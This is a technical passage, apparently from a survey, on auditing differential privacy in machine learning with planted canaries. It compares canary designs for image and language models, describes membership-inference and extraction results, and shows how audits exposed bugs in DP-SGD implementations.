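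This weakness appeared in the CIFAR-10 tests without differential privacy, where optimised canaries reached a TPR of only 11% without the penalty, half the rate for mislabelled photographs. With the penalty, the TPR rose to 31%. On CIFAR-100, IBIS did only slightly better than wrong labels, with a TPR of 35% compared with 33%. Interference may explain the smaller gain, because 1,000 random CIFAR-100 images include only about ten from each class, compared with about 100 on CIFAR-10, so they are less likely to resemble one another.

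IBIS also did better when its canaries were designed to match the audited training. The 31% came from canaries designed with the same random crops and flips that the audited model used. When the design left out the crops and flips, IBIS reached 21%, about the same as mislabelled photographs. The metagradient canaries reached only 15% in this setting, so they did worse than mislabelled photographs.

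For DP-SGD, Dagréou and colleagues added clipping to the design process. At a theoretical ε of 10, this raised their canaries' average empirical ε from 0.72 to 0.98. Metagradient canaries averaged 0.86 and mislabelled ones 0.45. IBIS no longer had a clear lead over the metagradient method, perhaps because the privacy noise outweighed the interference that the IBIS penalty removes.

### OptiFluence: one canary for many runs

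In *OptiFluence*, Yaghini, Aerni and colleagues (2026) optimise a single canary for multi-run audits. They choose a starting image by its influence and then improve it by differentiating through training. With only one canary, there is no interference between canaries, and they can optimise solely for detectability. On four image datasets, including one of skin lesions, they report near-perfect detection and much better results than with hand-made canaries.

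Dagréou and colleagues tested OptiFluence under the harder conditions, with augmentation and weight averaging. The table compares the methods on CIFAR-10 without differential privacy, at a false positive rate of 5%. Design times are for one NVIDIA A100 GPU.

| Canary | Canaries designed | Design time | Training runs audited | TPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong label | 1,000 | None | 1 | 22% |
| Metagradient | 1,000 | 96–120 hours | 1 | 15% |
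| IBIS | 1,000 | 1.2 hours | 1 | 31% |
| OptiFluence | 1 | 2.5 hours | 1,288 | 72% |

OptiFluence's audit took another 167.5 hours, while a one-run audit took about eight minutes. The higher TPR may not be due only to a better design method, because a multi-run audit can use just the most detectable image, but a one-run audit needs many images, including the thousandth most detectable.

Designing the metagradient canaries took more than half as long as the entire multi-run audit. An auditor who used them only once would lose most of the time saved by a one-run audit. Boglioni and colleagues argue that the design time is reasonable because an auditor can design the canaries once per dataset and reuse them for other models and privacy levels.

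### Do the canaries work on other models?

Canaries designed on one model can be reused only if they remain detectable in another. The DP-SGD results above already involve such a transfer, because the metagradient canaries were designed on a small network trained without differential privacy and then tested on a larger one trained with DP-SGD, or on a different simple network for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. Boglioni and colleagues also tested them on ViT-Tiny, a small vision transformer that differs much more from ResNet-9 in architecture. The table again shows the empirical ε from paired guesses at ε = 8, for training from scratch and for fine-tuning.

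| Canary, on ViT-Tiny | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Right label | 0.09 / 0.29 | 0.17 / 0.40 |
| Wrong label | 0.18 / 0.42 | 0.06 / 0.09 |
| Metagradient | 0.71 / 1.74 | 0.87 / 1.95 |
| Gradient Max | 0.50 / 0.21 | 0.93 / 1.08 |

The metagradient canaries transferred well to the transformer, and after fine-tuning they gave higher bounds there than on the Wide ResNet. Gradient Max no longer led on CIFAR-10. With a pretrained model, its empirical ε fell from 1.79 on the Wide ResNet to 0.21 on the transformer, below that of mislabelled photographs.

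The size of a gradient depends on the model as well as the image, so an image with a very large gradient in one ResNet-9 may have an ordinary one in a transformer. The metagradient method trains a new network from new random weights at each of its 500 steps, which favours canaries that work on more than one model. Mislabelling an image doesn't depend on a particular network either, but it didn't consistently help here either. The bounds from mislabelled canaries were higher than those from correctly labelled ones on CIFAR-10 but lower on CIFAR-100.

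Yaghini and colleagues report that their canaries work equally well on different, larger models, which would let an outside auditor design a canary without access to the developer's training system. The IBIS results are for canaries designed and audited on the same architecture, so they do not show whether interference stays low on a different model. It might not, because two images with dissimilar representations in one network can have similar ones in another.

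### How much of the difference is luck?

Results vary so much between audits that comparing single audits often ranks canaries in the wrong order. At a theoretical ε of 10, audits with IBIS canaries gave an average result of 0.98, with a standard deviation of 0.38. If results were roughly normally distributed, a single audit with mislabelled canaries would give a higher result than one with IBIS canaries about 18% of the time, and one with correctly labelled photographs would give a higher result than one with mislabelled ones about 31% of the time. If the observed difference of 0.12 between IBIS and metagradient canaries is real, separating them by two standard errors would take about 65 audits of each.

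Small positive bounds may not indicate leakage. For correctly labelled MNIST digits, separate guesses gave an average empirical ε of about 0.2 at every theoretical ε from 1 to 8, although real leakage should fall as the guarantee becomes stricter. Paired guesses gave almost exactly zero for the same kind of canary. Boglioni and colleagues tried many numbers of guesses and reported the highest bound, which makes chance successes more likely to look like leakage. An empirical ε also cannot be negative, so unlucky audits don't cancel out lucky ones in the average. Differences of 0.1 or 0.2 between canaries in these tables are therefore weak evidence. Metagradient canaries lead mislabelled ones by much more than that on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST.

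### Why the bounds stay far below the theoretical ε

The highest average bound in any of these one-run audits was 1.95, from the fine-tuned transformer, for a theoretical ε of 8. Planting more canaries would probably not close the gap. At ε = 10, IBIS had a TPR of 9.4% at an FPR of 5%. With Gaussian scores, these rates correspond to a μ of about 0.33 and an ε of about 1.25, regardless of the number of canaries. The reported bound of 0.98 is already close to that. A Gaussian curve with ε = 10 would allow a TPR of about 64% at the same FPR, so the scores provide much less evidence of leakage than the guarantee permits. This calculation uses only one threshold and an average over all the canaries, so it could miss a few that leak far more than the rest.

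Part of the shortfall in the measured bound comes from seeing only the final model, where later noise can hide the effect of even a strong canary. Another part comes from planting hundreds of canaries in one model, where they interfere with each other's memorisation. In the multi-run audit by Modi and colleagues, a single ClipBKD canary gave a bound of 2.93 on CIFAR-10, three times the best one-run average at the same theoretical ε, although the networks and statistical methods also differed. Training conditions matter too, as starting from a pretrained model raised the bound for the same metagradient canaries on all four datasets, from about 0.7 to between 1.2 and 1.5.

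Better canary designs may still close some of the remaining gap. The metagradient method optimises its canaries for training without clipping or noise, and IBIS can include clipping but leaves out noise. Canaries designed this way may depend on fine details that a model can learn in ordinary training but that DP-SGD's noise obscures. Including the noise in the design would favour canaries whose effect survives it, but the auditor would have to average over many noisy runs to see which pixel changes help.

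## What takes the place of a wrong label in language models?

The closest equivalent of a wrong label in a language model is an improbable next token, such as "lorry" after "The capital of France is". An auditor can mislabel a photograph because the label is separate from the image, but the text that trains a language model has no separate label. The model learns to predict each token, which is a word or piece of a word, from the tokens before it. Every token is therefore the target of one prediction and part of the input for later ones.

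### Surprise and gradient length

A language model predicts each token by classification, and its classes are all the tokens in its vocabulary, about 260,000 in Google's Gemma 3 models. If the model gives probability p to the token that actually comes next, the loss on that token is −ln p. The loss on a sequence is the sum of the losses on its tokens. As with images, the gradient calculation starts from the difference between prediction and target, which here is a vector with a length between 1 − p and 1.41 · (1 − p).

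| Probability of the next token | Loss | 1 − p |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 50% | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| 10% | 2.3 | 0.9 |
| 0.1% | 6.9 | 0.999 |
| 1 in 260,000 | 12.5 | Almost 1 |

*ProFit* (2026) proves that the lower bound on the length of the gradient over all parameters is larger for improbable tokens. The proof assumes that small parameter changes can move the logits in any direction. In reinforcement learning, *Do Not Let Low-Probability Tokens Over-Dominate in RL for LLMs* (2025) measured this gradient and found its length roughly proportional to 1 − p, where p is the token's probability.

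The last two rows of the table have almost the same gradient at the output, although their losses differ by 5.6. Once a token is unlikely, making it even less likely raises the loss but barely increases this gradient. Whether that makes the canary easier to detect depends on how much of the added loss training can remove.

### Random secrets

The random number that Carlini and colleagues planted in 2018 was improbable, but they chose it mainly because the model could not learn it from the rest of the data. A low loss alone is poor evidence of memorisation. Any decent model of English assigns a higher probability to "Mary had a little lamb" than to a string of unrelated words, even if only the string was in its training data. Exposure therefore depends on a secret's rank among the possible alternatives, not on its loss alone. In the 2018 experiment, the second-ranked number differed from the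 planted one in one digit, and the model assigned it a probability about 15 times lower.

They also tested Smart Compose, Google's tool for completing sentences in emails, with canaries of five or seven words, some or all of them random. The model showed no sign of memorising a canary inserted once among a billion sequences. A canary inserted 10,000 times ranked in the top thousandth of possible phrases, still far too low for their extraction method to find it. *Unmasking the Secret Code* uses the same kind of comparison because it can detect slight increases in a secret's probability even when the secret doesn't appear in the generated text.

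### Rare tokens and rare pairs

In *Privacy Auditing of Large Language Models* (2025), Panda, Tang and colleagues looked for secrets that are easier to detect than random ones. Each of their canaries is a prefix followed by a secret, usually a single token. They fine-tuned models on PersonaChat, a set of conversations in which people describe themselves, and computed the loss only on the secret. The middle columns of the table give the TPR at an FPR of 1% without differential privacy, for models trained on each canary about once. The last column averages four audits of GPT-2 small with a theoretical ε of 4.

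| Secret | GPT-2 small | Qwen2.5-0.5B | Llama-3.2-1B | Empirical ε with DP-SGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random token | 4% | 4% | 44% | 0.09 |
| Token that is rare in the data | 11% | 15% | 50% | 0.49 |
| Pair of tokens that rarely occur together | 20% | 19% | 52% | 0.54 |
| Token the model considers least likely | 7% | 7% | 39% | 0.23 |
| New token, used only in canaries | 42% | 50% | 28% | 0.97 |

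Among existing tokens, rare pairs did better than the model's own least likely token on eight of the ten models tested without differential privacy, which suggests that surprise isn't all that matters. A token can be unlikely after one prefix but common elsewhere in the data, so other examples keep adjusting its weights. If a token appears nowhere else, other examples barely change its weights, and the canary's effect on them remains. Leverage plays a similar role in least squares.

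Steinke and colleagues had already used this idea in their audits of Gemma 2, taking tokens that were in the model's vocabulary but absent from PersonaChat. Entirely new tokens go further, because no real user's message could contain one, but they are fair in an audit, as prepared starting weights are. New tokens are not always the strongest choice, as the Llama result shows. Raising Llama's learning rate from 2 × 10⁻⁵ to 5 × 10⁻⁵ nearly doubled the new tokens' TPR, from 28% to 55%, but reduced accuracy.

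The private audits needed favourable conditions. When each canary appeared in only one batch instead of about 100, the empirical ε was zero. Prefixes of random tokens gave an empirical ε of 0.84, compared with 0.63 for real text. Panda and colleagues suggest that this is because the model also learns other continuations of natural prefixes from ordinary data, and these interfere with learning the secret. Computing the loss on the prefix as well as the secret reduced the empirical ε to zero. The highest bound in any setting was 1.29, for rare pairs and for new tokens on a larger GPT-2. With only 100 guesses, a perfect attack would have given about 3.5.

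### Text sampled at high temperature

A language model can also write the canaries. Mitchell and colleagues asked Gemma 3 for plausible internal emails from an American energy company around the year 2000 and raised the sampling temperature T to make the text less predictable. Every logit is divided by T before the softmax. If one token is 90 times as likely as another at T = 1, it is 9.5 times as likely at T = 2 and 4.5 times as likely at T = 3. As T increases, the output approaches uniformly random tokens.

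The emails written at T = 0.8 or 1 read like office correspondence. At T = 2, they start coherently and then drift into fragments, and at T = 3 they are mostly a jumble of scripts and languages. Even this jumble is not completely random, because each token still depends on those before it.

Mitchell and colleagues compared these canaries with five other kinds, using the first 60 tokens of each:

- uniformly random tokens
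- real emails that they had kept out of the training data
- a template filled with invented personal details
- rare pairs, adapted from the design above, with one pair repeated 30 times
- the first 30 tokens of a real email, followed by 30 tokens that the model wrote and found moderately surprising

The last design comes from earlier work on synthetic text. Its beginning resembles the private data, and its ending supplies the surprise.

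They fine-tuned the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 on about 466,000 Enron emails using LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small adapter in each layer. The adapter's rank, here 64, limits how many independent directions each layer can change in. For each kind of canary, they included 3,000 in the training data and excluded another 3,000. They trained for one pass over the data, with one to 30 copies of every included canary. Ten copies of each made up 6.4% of the training data, far more than a developer would want in a product.

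The score is the canary's log-probability under the fine-tuned model minus its log-probability under the pretrained one. The subtraction removes differences that existed before fine-tuning, so a naturally predictable email doesn't look like a memorised one. Mitchell and colleagues then estimate μ from these scores.

The main results are for models trained without differential privacy. High-temperature canaries were the easiest to detect at every number of repetitions, and the strangest of them were detected perfectly. Random-token canaries were harder to detect unless the model saw each one 30 times. Canaries generated by the smaller, 1-billion-parameter Gemma at T = 2 were also detected perfectly in the larger model with ten copies of each, but the two models share a tokenizer and have similar training data.

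### Too strange to learn

Reproducing a random token from a vocabulary of 260,000 requires about 18 bits. A 60-token random canary therefore requires about 1,100 bits, and 3,000 such canaries require over three million. The moderately surprising endings in the prefix design require only about five to seven bits per token, because the pretrained model supplies the rest. Detecting a canary requires much less than perfect recall, but a small adapter still has to divide its capacity among thousands of unrelated sequences.

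Mitchell and colleagues tested the effect of capacity on the 1-billion-parameter model with ten copies of each canary.

| What fine-tuning could change | Easiest canaries to detect |
|---|---|
| Adapter of rank 4 | T = 0.8 to 1 |
| Adapter of rank 16 | T = 1.5 |
| Adapter of rank 64 | T = 2 |
| All weights | Every kind above T = 1, including random tokens |

The best temperature rises with capacity, which is what we would expect if very strange text can expose more memorisation but is harder to learn. An auditor who tests a small adapter only with random tokens may therefore wrongly conclude that it memorises little. *Benchmarking Empirical Privacy Protection for Adaptations of Large Language Models* (2026) reports a related pattern for Pythia 1B, where exposure was higher after full fine-tuning than with LoRA. The difference appeared only without differential privacy. At a theoretical ε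 of 8, exposure was close to 1.44, the average for secrets that a model has not memorised.

### Detecting a canary and recovering it

Mitchell and colleagues also tested recovery by giving the model the first 50 tokens of a canary and checking whether it could produce the next ten. The best canaries for this test were generated at temperatures of 0.8 to 1.5, lower than for detection. Detection adds up small increases in probability over the whole text, while recovery requires the right token to become the most probable one at nearly every step, which is easier if it was already fairly likely.

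Repetition greatly affects whether a secret can be recovered from a model. Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026), in *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, planted email addresses and phone numbers in the fine-tuning data of four models with one to two billion parameters. In one test on Gemma 2, they used the same 50 secrets and changed only the number of copies. The model produced none of them after one copy, 36% after five and 90% after ten. Other models needed more copies, and Gemma 3 1B still produced less than 10% at 20 copies in the main experiment.

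Detection scores predicted poorly which secrets would be extracted. An ordinary loss score ranked an extracted secret above an unextracted one 69% of the time, and a newer membership test did so 54% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance. An auditor who wants to know whether a model will reveal phone numbers therefore has to try to extract them.

Noor and colleagues extracted nothing in 9,600 attempts from models trained with DP-SGD at ε = 5. The privacy guarantee nearly ensures this for a secret that appears once in the training data. If the secret is a phone number with seven random digits, training on it can raise an attacker's chance of producing it from one in ten million to at most about one in 40,000. For a secret repeated 50 times, the guarantee is far too weak to rule out extraction, so the result shows only that these attacks failed on these models. The private models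 also performed much worse on their ordinary tasks. Llama's accuracy on a test of logical inference was 47%, compared with 81% when training used clipping without noise.

### High-temperature canaries under private training

Mitchell and colleagues' experiments with DP-SGD used the smaller Gemma, one copy of each canary and a noise multiplier of 2⁻⁸, about 0.004. The theoretical μ is about 13,000 if a canary could be in every batch and about 570 if it enters only five. A μ of 7 already permits almost perfect detection, so neither value gives any practical privacy protection.

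The noise still hid most canaries. When the private model had trained long enough to match the non-private one's loss on new emails, only the high-temperature canaries gave an estimated μ above 1.35, which corresponds to a TPR of 75% at an FPR of 25%. After about half as many steps, only those generated at T = 0.8 to 1.5 did. The canaries that were strongest in non-private training no longer exceeded this threshold, which suggests that the best temperature also falls when noise and fewer steps make learning harder. These experiments show that the choice of canary can decide whether an audit detects memorisation, but not how close high-temperature text comes to the theoretical ε at the noise levels developers use for real protection.

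### When the auditor sees only generated text

Some organisations fine-tune a model on private records, keep the model secret, and release only text it generates. The auditor then cannot see the model's probabilities, and a canary that would be easy to detect from them may be undetectable in the text.

A model that guessed uniformly would give a canary of 60 random tokens a probability of about 10⁻³²⁵. If fine-tuning raised this to 10⁻¹⁰⁰, anyone who could query the model would detect the canary immediately, but it would never appear in 100,000 generated emails. A more natural canary is more likely to affect the output, because the model uses the canary's words and topics in contexts that arise during generation.

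An existing attack counts pairs of neighbouring tokens in the released text and gives a canary a higher score if its pairs are common there. Mitchell and colleagues instead fine-tune a second model on the released text and score the canaries on that model relative to the pretrained one. A canary may make many related words slightly more frequent in the text even if none of its phrases appear in full. Training the second model combines these small shifts in its weights.

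Each fine-tuned 12-billion-parameter Gemma generated 100,000 emails, and another copy of the pretrained model was trained on those emails for five passes. The table gives the estimated μ when the fine-tuned model had been trained on ten copies of each canary.

| Canary | Counting pairs | Second model | TPR at 1% FPR, second model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random tokens | 0.20 | 0.61 | 2% |
| Real emails | 0.23 | 1.45 | 12% |
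| Real beginning, surprising ending | 0.27 | 2.04 | 17% |
| T = 1 | 0.23 | 2.23 | 18% |
| T = 2 | 0.16 | 2.50 | 33% |
| T = 3 | 0.18 | 2.52 | 24% |

Counting pairs recovered little or nothing. Each μ is the largest over many thresholds, so an attack with no information would also score roughly 0.2. The second model's results are well above that, although Mitchell and colleagues report its best result from any point in training, which favours it slightly.

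The strange T = 3 emails did better here as canaries than the argument about rare output would suggest. They begin with a fairly normal subject line, and the model may have learned and reused their general style. When the signal was weak, with only three copies of each canary, plainer text worked better instead, with a μ of 0.70 for T = 0.8 and 0.26 for T = 3.

Keeping the model secret therefore gave real protection in this experiment, since the same T = 3 canaries were perfectly detectable in the model itself. But an attacker who correctly flags a quarter or a third of the included canaries at a 1% false positive rate has still learned a lot from artificial emails. The second model could also complete some of the canaries. The attack takes fairly little compute, since training the second model took 128 chip-hours, compared with 800 to generate the emails.

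### Private Evolution: votes instead of gradients

Private Evolution generates synthetic text without training a model on private data, so a canary cannot work by producing a large gradient. A server sends every user the same bank of candidate texts. Each user's device finds the candidates most similar to the user's own records and votes for them. The server adds up the votes with Gaussian noise, keeps the candidates with the highest noisy totals, and uses a public language model to generate similar texts. The privacy guarantee covers everything one user contributes.

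*Canaries in the Bank* audits this process by planting a user with 64 known records. The server also replaces 64 of the 8,192 candidates with probes, which are texts intended to attract only that user's votes. Every user still receives the same bank, and the rest of the process is unchanged.

A user's votes form a vector with one entry per candidate, which the device clips to a length of at most C = 0.1, just as DP-SGD clips a gradient. Each record votes for five candidates, and each vote counts for 1/320. If all 320 votes go to different candidates, the vector has length 0.056, so the user contributes less than C. If they all go to the 64 probes, the length is at least 0.125 before clipping, so the canary user contributes the full C. Other users' votes for the same probes act as background noise, so the vector's direction matters as well.

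The audit tried real users as canaries, with exact copies or paraphrases of their records as probes. An exact copy is certain to get a vote from its record, but only one of that record's five. The most sophisticated natural attack picks paraphrases that attract many votes from the canary user and few from others. The strongest attacks use an artificial user whose records are random strings, and the probes are more random strings that ordinary users are unlikely to vote for.

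Each user took part with probability 10%, and the theoretical ε for one round of voting was 1.695. The table gives the highest bound among five canary users for Yelp reviews and Twitter posts.

| Attack | Yelp | Twitter |
|---|---|---|
| Best paraphrases | 0.560 | 0.682 |
| Random strings, chosen to attract the most votes | 1.110 | 1.088 |

The random strings' result is a third below the guarantee of 1.695, probably entirely because of the counting method. An attack shows the full 1.695 only at a threshold that flags about 53 rounds in a million with the canary user and eight in a million without. The audit simulated a million rounds of each kind and used the direct formula with Clopper-Pearson limits. Under those conditions, a perfect canary would typically give about 1.0, and the best of five would give about 1.1.

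The weaker results for natural text depend partly on the server's bank of candidates. When the server used three public examples to write candidates more like the users' posts, the best paraphrases reached 0.932 on the Twitter data and random strings reached 1.063. On Yelp, the better-matched bank lowered the paraphrase result to 0.439.

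## What do readings above or below the promised bound mean?

An empirical ε above the theoretical one means there is an error in the audit, the training code, or the comparison between the two numbers. A lower value is much less informative, because a weak audit gives a low result whether or not the code is correct.

When a reading is above the promised bound, the audit is the first thing to check. An auditor who picks the best threshold using the same scores that are used to compute the bound, or assumes a Gaussian curve that doesn't apply, can make correct code appear to break its guarantee. Even a valid 95% bound is too high up to one time in 20, so an auditor who suspects a fault should repeat the audit at a stricter confidence level.

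### Faults planted on purpose

In their 2023 audit, Nasr and colleagues checked whether the dot-product test could catch typical programming mistakes. They put three faults, one at a time, into code for a single DP-SGD step with a claimed ε of 1.27.

The first fault was clipping the average gradient of the batch instead of each example's gradient, so one example with a very large gradient could determine most of the average. Every statistical method tested gave a bound above 1.27, but only the Gaussian formula gave an ε high enough to reveal how severe the fault was, at more than 35. The other methods gave values below 10, which might have led a developer to think that some privacy remained.

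In the second test, the random number generator could start from only 100 seeds, so only 100 noise vectors were possible. Someone who knew these vectors could subtract each one from the update and see which left a plausible gradient. The Gaussian formula detected this fault, as did one earlier method, but the direct formula missed it. An official code example for JAX, a machine-learning library, had contained a similar mistake because it reused a seed when adding noise to different sets of parameters.

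The third fault was that the noise was too weak. The Gaussian formula detected this when the true ε was 1.57, which at δ = 10⁻⁵ corresponds to noise about 17% weaker than it should be. The other methods did not detect it even at a true ε of 2.17, when the noise was about 38% too weak.

These audits put the canary in every batch, so, as Nasr and colleagues warn, they would probably miss biased batch sampling.

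### A mislabelled digit exposes a real fault

In *Debugging Differential Privacy* (2022), Tramèr, Terzis and colleagues audited the public code for Backpropagation Clipping, a variant of DP-SGD that clips the inputs and error signals of each layer instead of the finished gradient. Its developers had reported 98.9% accuracy on MNIST with ε = 0.21, which beat the previous best result by a factor of 30.

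The canary was a test digit with a wrong label and a checkerboard pattern in one corner. To choose the digit, Tramèr and colleagues audited each of the first 25 test images with 1,000 models and kept the one that gave the highest bound. They set the threshold on separate models, then trained 200,000 new ones, half of them with the canary. The canary's loss fell below the threshold in 4,922 of the models trained with it and 174 of those trained without it. These counts show that ε was above 2.79, with at most a one-in-ten-billion chance of error. Training a thousand models, which takes about eight hours on one GPU, would have been enough to reject the claimed 0.21 at 99% confidence.

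The code mishandled the batch size. The loss was an average over the batch, so the code divided each example's error signal by the batch size before clipping it. It then calculated the noise as if one example could shift the batch gradient by only the clipping limit divided by the batch size. One example could shift it by the full limit, so the noise was too small by a factor of 4,096. Tramèr and colleagues knew of two earlier implementations with very similar mistakes.

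They suggest a simple check that would have caught this bug. A batch of B examples can't have a gradient longer than B times the most that one example can contribute, and the gradients in this code were longer than that.

### Locating a fault

The canary showed that the code was broken but not where. *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice* (Cebere, Erb and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that locates such faults. It runs the program on one dataset and records the output of every function that adds noise. It then runs the program on a neighbouring dataset, using the recorded outputs in place of the new ones. Any step that is supposed to depend only on those outputs should give the same result in both runs, so a difference reveals a leak. The tool also measures how much each noise function's input changes between runs and reports an error if the change exceeds the maximum declared in the code.

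Using this tool and statistical tests of individual noise functions, they found 13 privacy violations in 12 open-source libraries, although they stopped at the first fault in each implementation. One library calculated its noise for data with outliers removed but then used the original data. Another ran two private calculations on the same column but counted the privacy loss from only one.

Opacus, a popular library for DP-SGD, set its expected batch size from the exact number of training examples. That number is private if neighbouring datasets can differ in size, so using it leaks information, although the leak matters only for small datasets. An auditor who measures only how far each update moves in the canary's direction could easily miss this leak.

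### Batches that don't match the proof

Code can also work as its developers intended but implement a different algorithm from the one in the proof. The standard proof assumes that each example enters each batch independently. Many developers shuffle the data and split it into batches of equal size, which is faster, but still report the ε for independent sampling.

*To Shuffle or not to Shuffle* measured the consequences using canary gradients. For a small network trained on Fashion-MNIST with a claimed ε of 1, the empirical ε was 3.46 with batches of 100 and 0.96 with batches of 1,000. Independent sampling may put the canary in several batches or in none, but shuffling puts it in exactly one batch per pass through the data, so an attacker can look for the batch that stands out.

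Forming the batches first and then shuffling their order was worse, giving an empirical ε of 1.00 for a claimed ε of 0.1. Chua, Kumar and colleagues (2024) reached a similar conclusion in *Scalable DP-SGD* by deriving lower bounds on the privacy loss from shuffled batches over several passes. They found substantial gaps compared with independent sampling.

### Adding a record or replacing one

A high reading can also come from comparing two definitions of privacy. The definition used so far, add/remove, compares datasets with and without one record. The replacement definition compares datasets of the same size that differ in one record.

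The right definition depends on what the attacker already knows. Suppose a hospital trains a model on patient records. If the attacker wants to know whether a particular woman was a patient there, the relevant datasets are one with her record and one without it. If the attacker knows that she was a patient and wants to learn her diagnosis, both datasets contain her record, but with different diagnoses.

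Replacing a record can shift the gradient sum by 2C, instead of the C possible when adding or removing one, because the old and new gradients may point in opposite directions. The same is true of paired canaries in a one-run audit. If every example is in every batch, this doubles the largest possible μ. At δ = 10⁻⁵, doubling μ from 1 to 2 raises ε from 4.4 to 10.

Changing only the label can come close to this limit. In the earlier ten-class example, a model that is 90% confident in "cat" produces a clipped gradient of length C for both the right label and the wrong label "lorry". The cosine between these gradients is −0.71, so replacing one label with the other shifts the sum by 1.85C. At 99% confidence, the right label's gradient is much shorter, and the shift is only 1.08C.

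Pradhan and colleagues built pairs of canaries to test this difference. The strongest pair was a Dirac canary and its opposite, which had −C in the same coordinate. They chose the coordinate that changed least during a trial run. Another pair used two copies of the same photograph, with the second given the label whose gradient pointed most nearly opposite to the first copy's. They trained half of their models with one member of the pair and half with the other, then tried to tell the two groups apart.

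In an image classifier whose last layer was retrained, the empirical ε from both pairs exceeded the theoretical ε for adding or removing a record when batches were large. It never exceeded the theoretical ε for replacing a record. The higher reading was not due to a bug in the code, because the add/remove guarantee does not promise the same ε against this attack. In a network trained from scratch on shopping records, the empirical ε from the gradient pair also exceeded the add/remove value, but the empirical ε from pairs of planted examples did not.

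Most libraries, including Opacus, calculate the add/remove ε, so a developer who wants to protect labels or other attributes could overestimate the protection. A general theorem converts any add/remove guarantee into a replacement guarantee by doubling ε and multiplying δ by 1 + e^ε. For ε = 4, this makes δ about 56 times larger. Pradhan and colleagues recommend calculating the replacement ε directly from the noise and sampling rate, which gives a tighter result.

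### Four causes of a low reading

An empirical ε can fall below the theoretical one because the canary is weak, the auditor has too few observations, the auditor can't see enough of the training, or the theoretical bound is loose for this training run. The table shows how each of the four can lead to the same empirical ε. In the table's examples, the theoretical μ is 1, which gives ε = 4.4 at δ = 10⁻⁵, and the auditor uses the Gaussian formula with a threshold fixed in advance, midway between the two groups' average scores.

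| Cause of the low result | Models in each group | μ between the two groups | Typical empirical ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too few models, with a perfect canary | 100 | 1 | 1.8 |
| Canary's gradient has length C/2 | 10,000 | 0.5 | 1.8 |
| Final model keeps a quarter of the updates' evidence | 10,000 | 0.5 | 1.8 |
| No example can produce a μ above 0.5 in this run | 10,000 | 0.5 | 1.8 |

In the first three rows, the algorithm may leak as much as the proof allows. The true privacy loss is smaller than that only in the last row.

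The auditor can narrow down the cause by changing one condition at a time. Training 10,000 models in each group would raise the first result to about 4.1. Pradhan and colleagues saw signs that even 2,500 models in total were too few, because their empirical ε was still rising at low sampling rates as they added models. A gradient canary removes the second cause, and access to every update removes the third. Better starting weights can also reveal that an audit is weak, as they did for Muthu Selva Annamalai and De Cristofaro.

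Even a strong canary can reveal little if the attack uses an unsuitable score. A defence called HAMP replaces a model's confidence values with values from random noise images, keeping only the order of the predicted classes. The canary's loss then reveals little, even if the model has memorised its label. Modi and colleagues reproduced an attack that ignores confidence and checks whether the model predicts the canary's label on 18 shifted and flipped copies. With 500 mislabelled canaries, the attack's TPR was 28.5% at an FPR of 0.1%.

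A programming error can also make the theoretical ε too high. Cebere and colleagues found that the accounting code in SmartNoise SQL, a library for private database queries, had left out a logarithm, so it always fell back on a more cautious formula and reported a higher ε than necessary. Even with a perfect attack, an auditor would measure an ε below the reported one.

Only the fourth cause would be good news, and an audit can't establish it by ruling out the others. Tramèr and colleagues point out that if their mislabelled digit had failed to reveal the fault, the privacy guarantee would still have had to hold for every other digit they might have planted.

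### Do canaries represent real people?

Differential privacy protects everyone in the data, including the person who is most exposed, and an average over ordinary records can hide that person. This is the argument for testing with a randomly mislabelled photograph, even though it may seem to reveal little about the privacy of a real person whose record is correct.

In *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading*, Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr illustrate this with an algorithm they call "name and shame", which reveals whether one particular person is in the data and nothing about anyone else. In a test on 50,000 people, an attacker's overall TPR can exceed the FPR by at most 0.002 percentage points, so the algorithm looks almost perfectly private even though it gives that one person no privacy.

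They found a less extreme version of this in ordinary training. They used 20,000 models trained without differential privacy on random halves of CIFAR-10 to measure how often an attacker could detect that each photograph had been used in training. At an FPR of 0.1%, the TPR was 4% across the whole dataset but 99.9% for the most exposed photograph. Many of the most exposed photographs had natural labelling errors, such as people labelled "truck". Others were ambiguous or unusual, such as a bird on a car or a boat on land.

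A randomly mislabelled example therefore resembles a kind of example found in real data. With 500 mislabelled canaries and only 64 models, Aerni and colleagues came close to the detection rate for the most exposed photograph. Using the 500 most exposed real photographs instead gave a true positive rate of only 63%, because exposure fell quickly after the first few photographs.

That rapid fall is also the main reason not to treat a canary's result as typical. Most people's records are much harder to detect than the worst one, so an empirical ε from a mislabelled canary does not estimate the average person's risk. How closely a canary matches the most exposed person's record also depends on the training method, so Aerni and colleagues recommend choosing canaries for each defence. Under DP-SGD, a wrong label often makes little difference, so a mislabelled canary may understate that person's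 risk.

How realistic an audit must be depends on its purpose. To find faults in code, an auditor can use any canary that the guarantee covers, including a gradient that no real record could produce. To estimate the risk to people in a particular dataset, the auditor needs canaries that resemble the dataset's most exposed records, and access similar to a real attacker's.

Aerni and colleagues used the second approach to compare DP-SGD with five defences that offer no proof of privacy. They reduced DP-SGD's noise until the model was about as accurate as the others, which made its theoretical ε too large to give a meaningful guarantee. DP-SGD still protected the canaries better than any of the five. This result is useful evidence about known attacks on the most exposed records, but it doesn't guarantee protection against a better attack.

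At a theoretical ε of 10, the filter that Modi and colleagues designed lowered the empirical ε measured with mislabelled canaries from 2.45 to 0.69 on MNIST and from 0.47 to zero on CIFAR-10. During training, it removed the examples with the most extreme gradients in each class, which amounted to 8.3% of the training examples in MNIST and 10% in CIFAR-10. Real records from small minorities can also look like outliers, and the model stops learning from them once the filter removes them. Modi and colleagues found that the harm to minority groups was mild if the group was large enough or the filter removed relatively few examples.
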